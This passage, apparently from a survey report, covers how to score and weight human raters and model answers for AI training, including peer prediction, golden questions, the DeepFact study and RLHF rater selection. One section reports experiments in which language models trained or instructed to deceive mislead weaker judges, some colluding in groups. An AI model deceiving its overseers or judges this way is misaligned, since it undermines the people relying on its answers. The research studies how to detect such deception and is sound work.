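| No | 40 | 70% | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.51 |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer, because 40% of people gave it and the group had predicted that only about 24% would. It is also correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. A majority vote would have chosen "yes".

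The score encourages honesty because people treat their own answer as evidence about what others will answer. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect more yes answers than people who disagree do. Each person therefore expects the group to underestimate how common their own answer is, so answering honestly gives them the best expected score. Prelec's proof assumes a very large group whose members would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.

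Choosing the surprisingly popular answer as the correct one also requires that people who know the truth know how many others don't. Suppose the 40 people who know the capital assume that most people know it, and predict that only 45% will say yes. If the other 60 predict 65%, the average prediction is 57%. Since 60% actually say yes, "yes" is surprisingly popular, and the method picks the wrong answer. This could easily happen with AI feedback, because specialists may not know how laypeople will judge an answer.

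Experiments support both uses. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brands, scientific terms and public figures they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. People paid according to the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than people who were not, even when they had another incentive to exaggerate. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tested the surprisingly popular answer on 490 questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The method made about 21% fewer errors than majority vote.

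The first experiment is about honesty and the second about truth. On a question of taste, the truth serum can still reward people for saying what they think, but we have no reason to believe the surprisingly popular answer is right.

### Picking forecasters before the results are in

Forecasting is a good way to test peer scores as weights, because organisers can calculate the weights before the answers are known and check them afterwards. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) did this with 14 sets of human forecasts in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*. They used peer prediction to estimate which forecasters were most skilled and gave them more weight. The combined forecasts were consistently more accurate than those from various existing methods that also had no access to past results.

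Peer scores can have an advantage over scores based on actual outcomes when there are few questions. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, scored forecasters against a stand-in for the outcome, such as an estimate derived from the whole group's forecasts. In data from a large geopolitical tournament, these scores did about as well as outcome-based scores when there were few questions.

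A single outcome is a very noisy measure of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first has the better Brier score by 0.01 on average, but it takes more than 300 questions for this gap to reach twice its standard error. If the group's average is always 68%, scoring both forecasters against that average favours the first on every question. But if the group's average is always 60%, the same method favours the second, less accurate forecaster on every question, and adding more questions doesn't correct this.

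In Cooke's expert panels, too, agreement was a good sign only where the panel as a whole was accurate. Tournament crowds are usually accurate, which may be why peer scores work for forecasters.

### Scoring language models without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI. When there is no answer key, another model usually judges a model's answers, but a capable model can mislead a weaker judge. Qiu and colleagues use the weaker model only to estimate how probable a piece of text is, so it doesn't have to judge which answer is right.

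Several models answer the same question. The weaker model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, the target, first on its own and then after reading another model's answer, the source. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Each answer serves as both source and target, and the scores are averaged. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who hasn't solved it can't predict the solver's answer. A stock reply that all models give earns nothing, because the expert already expects it.

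If all the models share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. Models trained on different data don't share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker result for models whose priors are independent draws from the same population. If there are enough answering models and enough experts, the possible gain from lying falls below any chosen limit ε. It is enough to have

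16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

of each. Here I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far the priors differ, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With I and L both equal to 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 models of each kind. Most of the experiments used a handful of answering models and a single expert, so their success is an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

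In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer scores to pick out 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers and trained the model on these with DPO. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less.

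Qiu and colleagues also compared honest models with copies instructed to deceive. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading sources. The pattern also held for a model that ordinary RLHF had taught to mislead people, without any instruction to deceive.

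The next table shows how often the honest copy outscored the deceptive one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Expert | Qwen2.5-3B answering | Qwen2.5-7B answering |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 80.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 74.1% |

The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters. The smallest experts did very well, but performance didn't fall steadily as size increased. The 3B expert was close to useless, and the 7B expert was almost as good as the smallest ones.

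Detecting lies is also different from detecting mistakes. Across individual answers, peer scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. The correlation was −0.04 with 3 billion parameters and −0.16 with 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A judge with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that these correlations are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong. When they averaged scores by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

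The method can also fail when many of the models are deceptive. With one 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models in a group were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover only a model that lies alone, not several that collude.

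Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several candidates on tasks with known answers. This is sensible because the results vary so much, but a developer still needs some golden questions. An expert that works well in mathematics may also fail in the humanities, where there are fewer known answers to test it on.

### Raters who care about risk

The guarantees so far concern average scores and assume that people value every extra point equally. That isn't true if a firm pays a bonus for scores above some cut-off or dismisses people who score below one.

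Under correlated agreement with just two items and the same raters as before, an honest rater has a 23% chance of scoring 1, a 72% chance of scoring 0, and a 5% chance of scoring −1. A rater who says "good" both times always scores 0. Honest rating has the higher average score, but if the firm dismisses anyone with a negative score, the safe choice is to say "good" without reading anything.

Zhang and colleagues therefore want scoring mechanisms to meet a stricter condition, stochastic dominance. An honest rater must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to score at or above any given threshold. Anyone who prefers higher scores then has a reason to be honest, whatever their attitude to risk. None of the existing mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues examined meets this condition without strong assumptions.

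One remedy is to turn the score into a lottery with a single prize, as Miller and colleagues had already suggested for people who dislike risk. On a scale from −1 to 1, the honest rater's average of 0.18 becomes a 59% chance of winning, against 50% for the rater who always says "good". With only two possible results, everyone prefers the higher chance. But luck hides most of the effect of effort. If raters earn points for plain agreement on 100 items, a single lottery makes the result ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to the noise. Holding separate lotteries for small groups of items recovers part of the lost sensitivity.

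Zhang and colleagues' own mechanism, enforced agreement, avoids lotteries when there are two possible answers. The organiser sets a target number for each answer in advance. If the target is 50 of each and a rater says "good" 70 times, the organiser randomly changes 20 of those to "bad" before counting agreements. Raters then can't gain by overusing the common answer. The changes affect only the score, so a developer could still train on the original answers.

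In simulations based on two real labelling datasets, when there were two possible answers, enforced agreement was usually the most sensitive of the mechanisms that meet the stricter condition. It also needed the smallest payments to produce a given level of effort. The guarantee would suit a choice between A and B, but it doesn't extend to scales with more options, such as Nvidia's scale from −3 to 3. The simulated raters responded perfectly to their incentives, but real raters may not understand the scoring.

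### Honest raters can share a mistake

A good peer score is evidence of effort and honesty when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that the rater is right. Suppose the raters in the first example can't tell good answers from bad ones, but can recognise convincing answers with probability 0.8. The calculations don't change, so the raters get the same scores and the same pay, but their ratings train the model to give convincing answers, whether or not they are good.

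A specialist among them may even score worse by being honest. Suppose a convincing answer cites a study that doesn't exist, and the specialist notices this but knows that 80% of the others will approve the answer. Under the logarithmic rule, the specialist expects a score of −0.99 for saying "bad" and −0.54 for saying "good". The honesty guarantee doesn't apply, because the specialist has a kind of information that the organiser's calculation leaves out. The truth serum could help if enough raters noticed the fake citation, but not if only one did.

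Peer scores therefore measure accuracy only when the truth is the main reason raters' answers agree. The same limit applies to methods that estimate raters' reliability from agreement but don't pay them for agreeing.

### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters care more about what the model will do than about their pay, perhaps because they want it to favour a political party, a product or a style of writing. In the first example, with a point worth 74 cents, a false report costs a rater about 20 cents on average. Lying on 500 comparisons would cost around $100, but lying only on the 20 that mention a certain product would cost about $4, which a company could easily pay.

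Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a person can sometimes get a model they like better by misreporting what they want.

A developer wants the model that gives two raters the most satisfaction in total. Suppose one rater cares only about directness and the other only about caution. Response A has half a unit of each quality. Response B has three-quarters of a unit of directness and no caution. If both raters are honest, A's total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B's is 0.75, so the developer picks A. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like directness. A appears to give that rater 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. The lie raises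 the first rater's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to 0.

With more raters, a single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. Preventing manipulation entirely can also lead to poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. This follows from a voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either let one voter decide or consider only two options.

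Their alternative is to estimate how much each rater values each quality and take the median instead of the average. Suppose five raters value caution at −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The average is 0.26 and the median is 0.5. If the first rater exaggerates and reports −10, the average drops to −1.54, while the median stays at 0.5.

This removes most of the incentive to lie, but some remains because the developer has to estimate these values from a limited number of comparisons. The upper limit on the gain from lying shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The proof assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the developer can adjust each quality independently. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, since making answers more cautious may also make them less direct. The median ignores how strongly people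 feel, which limits the influence of exaggeration but also of sincere strong preferences.

### Updating weights when the truth comes out later

Other raters mainly want influence or pay. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a platform that collects people's probabilities, combines them, and updates each person's weight once the truth is known. For example, drivers might report whether a road is congested, and road sensors confirm it later.

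A badly designed update rule encourages raters to exaggerate. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 if their probability is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if within 0.5, and zero otherwise. A rater who believes congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60% and 0.6 for reporting 80%.

Hedge, a standard method in machine learning, has a subtler version of this problem. It multiplies a rater's weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η controls how fast weights change. With η = 2, a rater who believes 70% expects a multiplier of 0.75 for reporting 90%, but only 0.70 for honestly reporting 70%. When weights are based on agreement, raters can gain influence by siding with the majority.

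Hao and Duan's rule instead multiplies the weight by

1 − α × squared error,

where α is a small positive number. The squared error is the Brier loss, and since the multiplier falls in a straight line as the loss rises, an honest report gives the highest expected weight. With α = 0.1, a rater whose loss is always 0.09 ends up with five times the weight of one whose loss is always 0.25 after 100 rounds. Over time, the platform's average loss comes close to that of the single best rater, or falls below it.

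They tested the rule by training versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy. The rule beat Hedge, agreement-based weights and the median. The median protects against raters with an agenda, but it did worse partly because it doesn't give more weight to the most accurate raters.

The proof assumes that raters want their own weight to be high, although their influence depends on their share of the total weight. It also requires that the correct answers eventually become known, so that reports can be checked against them. Hao and Duan say that such checks are unavailable in ordinary crowdsourcing, and they are also unavailable for most comparisons of essays or advice. Occasional errors in the checks do limited damage. With an error rate of 10%, the best false report differs from the honest one by at most 10 percentage points.

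A high weight can also help a rater who wants to change the model. The rater could answer honestly for months on questions the developer can check, then use the influence this earns on the few questions nobody can check. A developer can limit this by letting weights vary widely only on questions with checkable answers and keeping them close to equal on the rest.

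## PhD specialists checking AI research reports against hidden tests

AI developers now spend heavily on raters with credentials. Mercor, a San Francisco firm, recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers and supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130 each. Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* describes such firms looking for specialists ranging from physicians to art historians.

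Hiring raters for their credentials makes sense only if credentialed people label accurately. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PhD-level specialists do by hiding claims with known answers among their ordinary work.

### Five specialists, fifteen reports

The specialists checked reports by "deep research" systems, AI tools that search the web at length and write up what they find. Huang and colleagues accepted only current PhD students who had reviewed papers in their area and published at least one peer-reviewed paper in it as first author. The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. In pilot work, professors were often less attuned to fine detail, despite their stronger credentials.

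Each student wrote six research questions on narrow topics they knew well. Three AI systems then wrote two reports each, and the student picked the one from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students at three reports each. The students checked about 40 sentences per report, mostly ones central to its argument or flagged by an automatic checker. For each sentence, they decided whether the wider literature supported it, which is harder than checking whether the cited source supports it.

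This arrangement suited the specialists about as well as any could. In the pilot, someone who worked on one branch of language-model research was slower and made more errors when checking a report on a neighbouring branch. A recruiter who asks only for a computer science PhD would not distinguish between the two branches.

### Planting errors

About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests. The planned ratio was one supported claim for every four unsupported ones, and the final test set had 143 hidden claims, 120 of them false.

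To make false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from reports, copying the kinds of mistakes AI systems make. In one sentence, they changed the share of bacterial cells in typical farm soils that carry a certain kind of antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another, they swapped the names of two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding. In a third, they changed "among the factors" behind language learners' listening scores to "the primary factor". This method needs little expertise, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong. For the true claims, they chose narrow statements with a clear citation, which a language model and then a person checked against the source.

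The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay. About a month after finishing, they saw the hidden claims and how the researchers had made them, and they agreed with the answer key on 99.3% of the claims. This suggests the key was sound, although the students had just seen the explanation when they judged it.

### Unaided accuracy of 60.8%

Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%, although they had reported high confidence. Someone who marked every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%.

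That comparison is unfair to the students, who didn't know that most of the hidden claims were false. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. If the students correctly approved all 23 true hidden claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. At those rates, they would label about 87% of the ordinary claims correctly, provided natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. If they approved only 12 of the 23, they caught 75 planted errors, and their accuracy on ordinary claims would be about 55%. The 60.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a specialist labels a typical sentence correctly. But the students did miss many planted errors. They caught at most 73% of them, and that many only if they wrongly rejected every true claim.

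The specialists also had little time. The project took a little over 400 hours of expert work, and the first round used about two-thirds of the specialists' time. That leaves less than half an hour per claim on average, while Huang and colleagues say that a difficult claim can take hours. The sample was also small, with 143 answers from five people. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, but it is wider because so few people gave them.

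The study's main limitation is that no laypeople checked the same claims. It is good evidence that doctorate-level specialists can miss many errors in their own subject, so a developer shouldn't treat a specialist's label as the truth. But it gives no reason to think that laypeople would do as well, and the pilot suggests they would do worse, since even a slight mismatch of subject hurt performance. The gap might depend on the type of error. A careful person with no degree could catch the swapped papers by opening both, but would probably struggle to see that a study's result doesn't generalise to another setting.

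### From labelling to judging disputes

In the next three rounds, an AI verifier checked every claim. Where its verdict differed from the existing label, the student read its evidence and decided whether to change the label. Each round used a stronger verifier. The verifiers included SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent, and Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents and runs follow-up queries on them.

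| Round | Verifier | Claims needing a decision | Share of specialists' time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as labellers working alone. Part of the gain clearly came from the verifiers. In round 1, SmolAgents was right on 104 of the 143 hidden claims, and the students were right on 87. The students then accepted its verdicts selectively. They switched to its answer on 32 of the 40 claims where it was right and they had been wrong, but on only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong and they had been right. This brought them to 115, more than either had got right alone. They corrected none of the 16 claims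 that both had got wrong.

It is hard to say how much the students' judgment depended on their training. Accuracy also improved when AI agents replaced the students and judged each other's evidence, and it made little difference whether the stronger agent judged the weaker or the reverse. Huang and colleagues infer that the available evidence limits the result more than the judge's skill does. If so, a less qualified person might also judge well, but nobody tested that.

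The later rounds also gave the students up to three more looks at claims they had already studied. No comparison group took a second look without a verifier, so some of the improvement may be due to extra time. Judging between two written arguments is also easier than searching a literature from scratch, and it was faster. A disputed claim in round 1 took a little over half as long as a claim in round 0, and one in later rounds took less than a third as long.

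The same five people scored about 61% when labelling and 80% to 91% when judging disputes. A weight based on labelling alone would therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust someone's judgment in disputes. Developers who use specialists as auditors should test them on hidden disputes in which the verifier is sometimes wrong.

### How many golden questions?

The hidden claims in DeepFact are golden questions, like the seed questions in Cooke's model. In two 2025 papers, Shang Liu and colleagues work out how many such questions a company needs and how to pay raters based on their results.

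In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume that a rater reads a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On the ones they read, they choose as a random member of the population would. If a share p of people prefer answer A, and an expert who checks the work prefers A with probability q, the rater and the expert agree with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

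The table shows this probability when the expert's preferences match the population's.

| People who prefer the more popular answer | Careful on all items | Careful on 80% | Always flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 75.6% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Suppose the company wants to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a fifth of the items. It would need over 60,000 checked comparisons on close calls, where people split 60 to 40, for the difference between them to reach twice its standard error. It would need about 160 where 90% of people agree. If the answer is certain, the careful rater never fails, and the other rater has only a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right.

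Real preference data contain many close calls. For three of the four datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues found that a company would have to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to keep the risk of a wrong verdict reasonably low, even under ideal conditions. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the inspector might have to redo half of them, and the company could just as well hire the inspector to do the labelling. The DeepFact results suggest that someone would then need to check the inspector.

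Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice. If a careful rater contradicts themselves on 5% of the repeats, someone who is careful only 80% of the time will do so on 14%, and about 40 repeats are enough to tell them apart. This works equally well on close calls, because it doesn't depend on what other people prefer. However, a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass easily.

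The model also treats every failure as a lack of effort. The students in DeepFact were well paid, motivated and confident, and still missed planted errors. A rater may score low on hard golden questions because they were careless or because the task was beyond them, and a bonus can help only with carelessness.

### Certain answers that look ordinary

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to conclude that golden questions should have answers that are known with certainty and should look like the rest of the work. A rater who can spot the golden questions may be careful only on those. The paper recommends using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred, because raters can game a small set.

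To find suitable questions with little effort, the researchers used the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence. But a comparison with an obvious winner tests attention and hardly tests expertise. The method also favours raters who think like the people whose choices trained the reward model. Planted errors like those in DeepFact suit specialists better, because the answer is certain without being obvious. They still have to resemble natural errors in both style and frequency. DeepFact's hidden claims looked ordinary but were about three times as likely to be false as the other claims.

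Liu and colleagues tested their second requirement on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two pairs were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw these two pairs presented like any other, while the rest saw them with a note giving the answer to pick.

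When the golden questions looked ordinary, people who passed them were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. When the golden questions were labelled, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points in the first version and 7 in the second, which fits the theory. But with about 45 people in each version and seven pairs per person, the 4-point difference between the gaps is smaller than its standard error, so it may be chance. Two questions are also far too few to judge an individual. Under the model, someone who guesses on a fifth of the items passes both questions 81% of the time, and someone who guesses on every item passes both 25% of the time.

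### Paying for results

A company that can measure how careful raters are can pay them for it, often through a fixed bonus for anyone who passes a threshold. But raters can respond by doing just enough to pass. If the bonus requires 80 correct answers out of 100 golden questions, a rater who is careful 80% of the time will average about 90 and almost certainly earn the bonus, so they gain practically nothing by reading the remaining fifth. Raising the threshold to 95 would restore the incentive, but a careful rater could then lose the whole bonus over a few honest mistakes.

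Paying a small amount for each correct golden question avoids the all-or-nothing cutoff of a single bonus. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the company can observe raters' effort directly. With n golden questions, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus and 1/n under payment per correct answer. On a long test, quadrupling the number of questions cuts the shortfall to a little under half with the bonus and to a quarter with payment per answer. No other scheme improves faster than 1/n. The result assumes that raters dislike risk and can adjust their effort finely, which seems realistic for raters who make hundreds of comparisons.

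### Self-declared expertise and verified training

The DeepFact students had proof of their expertise, but recruiters on large platforms often have only a person's word for it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows that such claims can be unreliable. The task was to classify uses of "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, referring to no particular person ("any expert worth their salt"), or referring to one specific person. The three types were about equally common, so guessing would be correct roughly 33% of the time.

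| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who declared skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Prolific workers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Linguistics students at the researcher's university | 7 | 80.8% |

The Prolific workers were all native English speakers, and almost none of the students were. Hartmann had recruited the students because they had done well in linguistics classes. Their lead suggests that selecting raters for relevant training helps when someone has verified it, but not when the raters have only ticked a box on a website. Hartmann thinks the box's wording was part of the problem, since "English language" doesn't clearly mean linguistics.

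The evidence for the students' advantage is weak, however. There were only seven students, and the difference between them and the self-declared experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is close to the subject of the test. The students also worked for someone at their own university, and may have tried harder than strangers online.

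Some of the errors were arguably the fault of the answer key. The instructions counted "everyone" as plural, but many participants treated it as generic, which fit the logic of the other definitions. Hartmann later revised the scheme. A company that scored raters on such items would penalize them for noticing a flaw in its guidelines, so it should read raters' explanations for common "mistakes" before it lowers anyone's weight.

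Hartmann also tried selecting people by performance. Four comments in each person's set could be understood only by reading the surrounding discussion, and Hartmann excluded anyone who scored below chance on these. Of the remaining linguistics students and self-declared experts, Hartmann kept the more accurate half. These 20 people averaged 78.5%, which is inflated because some of the same answers were used to select them. Even so, it is below the average of the seven unselected students.

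Only two of those seven students were among the 20 selected. The students averaged 80.8%, so most of the other five are very unlikely to have been in the less accurate half, and the four-comment check probably removed them. If so, a very short test removed most of the best group. The selection also discarded 23 of the 41 self-declared experts, whom Hartmann had already paid. That raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students.

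## Weighting raters by agreement when training language models

Developers who have no golden questions can judge raters by how often they agree with the developers or with other raters. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about whether to select raters this way.

### OpenAI's screening and Anthropic's lack of it

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on feedback from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often a candidate's choices matched their own. The researchers also marked candidates' answers to delicate prompts out of seven, and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. They used 75% agreement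 and a mark of six as soft cutoffs, but made the final choice subjectively. They didn't ask for degrees in any particular subject.

This test makes the researchers' judgment the standard, as the paper acknowledges: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers also instructed labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who preferred a useful answer with a small falsehood could therefore be right in the first phase and wrong in the second.

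The 75% cutoff was demanding. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a typical researcher tested for agreement with a colleague on a similar task might have narrowly missed the cutoff.

OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers from the same suppliers without screening them, and used them only for evaluation. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. This gives no sign that screening made raters more consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that screening made them less consistent, because the two groups may have judged different material. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 by a similar margin, so the screened labelers' tastes were not unusual on that broad comparison.

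Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the early data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were the most sophisticated and varied. They didn't remove anyone for disagreeing about which answers were better, and largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, heavily checked dataset.

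They dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, each therefore has 4% of the influence on average.

The researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If every comparison had a correct answer, and the researchers and workers found it independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was right about 75% of the time. But two people who never make mistakes could also agree 63% of the time because they want different things from an AI.

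Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. A likely reason is that training on many people's choices averages out individual mistakes, though it can't remove mistakes that most of them share. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. In a separate test, the reward model made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

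*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* classifies OpenAI's labelers as extending the designers' judgment and Anthropic's as supplying evidence. It argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters are supposed to follow the designers or report facts, because either way they have a single target. If raters represent a population, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn, so they shouldn't be tested for agreement. By this reasoning, OpenAI's check suited its purpose, although asking labelers which groups they could speak about introduced a second purpose, representation.

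*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of AI answers, set a stricter standard than OpenAI's. Inspectors accepted a batch of labels only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Early on, researchers and raters had disagreed on questions such as how an AI should handle gun control and marijuana legalisation. The raters may have become better at recognising harm, or may just have learned the researchers' position. OpenAI has said less about its raters since 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no further information about how OpenAI selected them for GPT-4 and later work.

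### Dawid and Skene's method

Screening raters against researchers' labels requires researchers to do some labelling, but a statistical method from medicine needs only the raters' own answers. Several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things, and often nobody can find out who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates in such cases.

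Their method assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has a fixed table of error rates. For a choice between answers A and B, the table gives the probability that the rater says A when A is truly better, and the probability that they say A when B is. Neither the labels nor the tables are known, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
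2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each rater's error table from them.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item in proportion to those probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters judge ten pairs. They all agree on four pairs. Of the other six, the third rater is outvoted on four, the second on one, and the first on one. To keep the arithmetic short, we use a single accuracy for each rater instead of a full table. Measured against the majority, the first two raters are each right on nine of the ten pairs, and the third is right on six.

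The next step uses Bayes' rule. The first two raters' votes now carry odds of 9 to 1, and the third's carry 1.5 to 1. When the first two disagree, their votes cancel, and the majority's choice is only 60% likely to be right. When they agree, their choice is about 98% likely to be right even if the third rater disagrees. Recalculated with these probabilities, the third rater's accuracy falls from 60% to 52%, then to 51% in the next round. It settles at 50%, so the rater's votes get no weight. The other two end at about 89%.

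The full table is useful because raters can be biased as well as careless. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters choose category 1, a third chooses category 2, and category 2 is four times as common. Each vote for category 1 is about twice as likely if category 1 is correct, so together the two votes favor it by about 4 to 1. The third rater's vote is eight times as likely if category 2 is correct. Because category 2 is also four times as common, the overall odds are 32 to 4 in its favor, which gives it an 89% probability of being correct even though most of the raters chose category 1.

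Passonneau and Carpenter also tried the method on real data, in which up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence chose which dictionary sense of a word the sentence used. The method gave most sentences a label with high certainty, including for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much. But the certainty is the model's own estimate, which assumes that raters' mistakes are independent. As with peer scores and Cooke's panels, agreement may only reflect a shared misconception.

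### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (not the DeepFact team) applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference data in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO first converts each rater's judgment of a pair of answers, A and B, into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie. It then estimates a three-by-three error table for each rater and the probabilities that each pair's true label is A, B or a tie. It drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie and uses the most probable label as the preferred answer for the rest.

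A rater's reliability score is the average of three numbers from the table: how often the rater says A when A is the estimated truth, B when it is B, and a tie when it is a tie. A rater who never calls a tie therefore can't score above 0.67, even with perfect judgment on everything else.

The next step measures how far the reliable raters agree on a pair. Ignoring ties, each rater's share of the vote is their reliability divided by the total for everyone who voted on that pair. If the shares for A and B add up to P and 1 − P, the consistency score is

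s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

This is one minus the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the shares are equal. RGPO then converts it into a multiplier,

w = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1),

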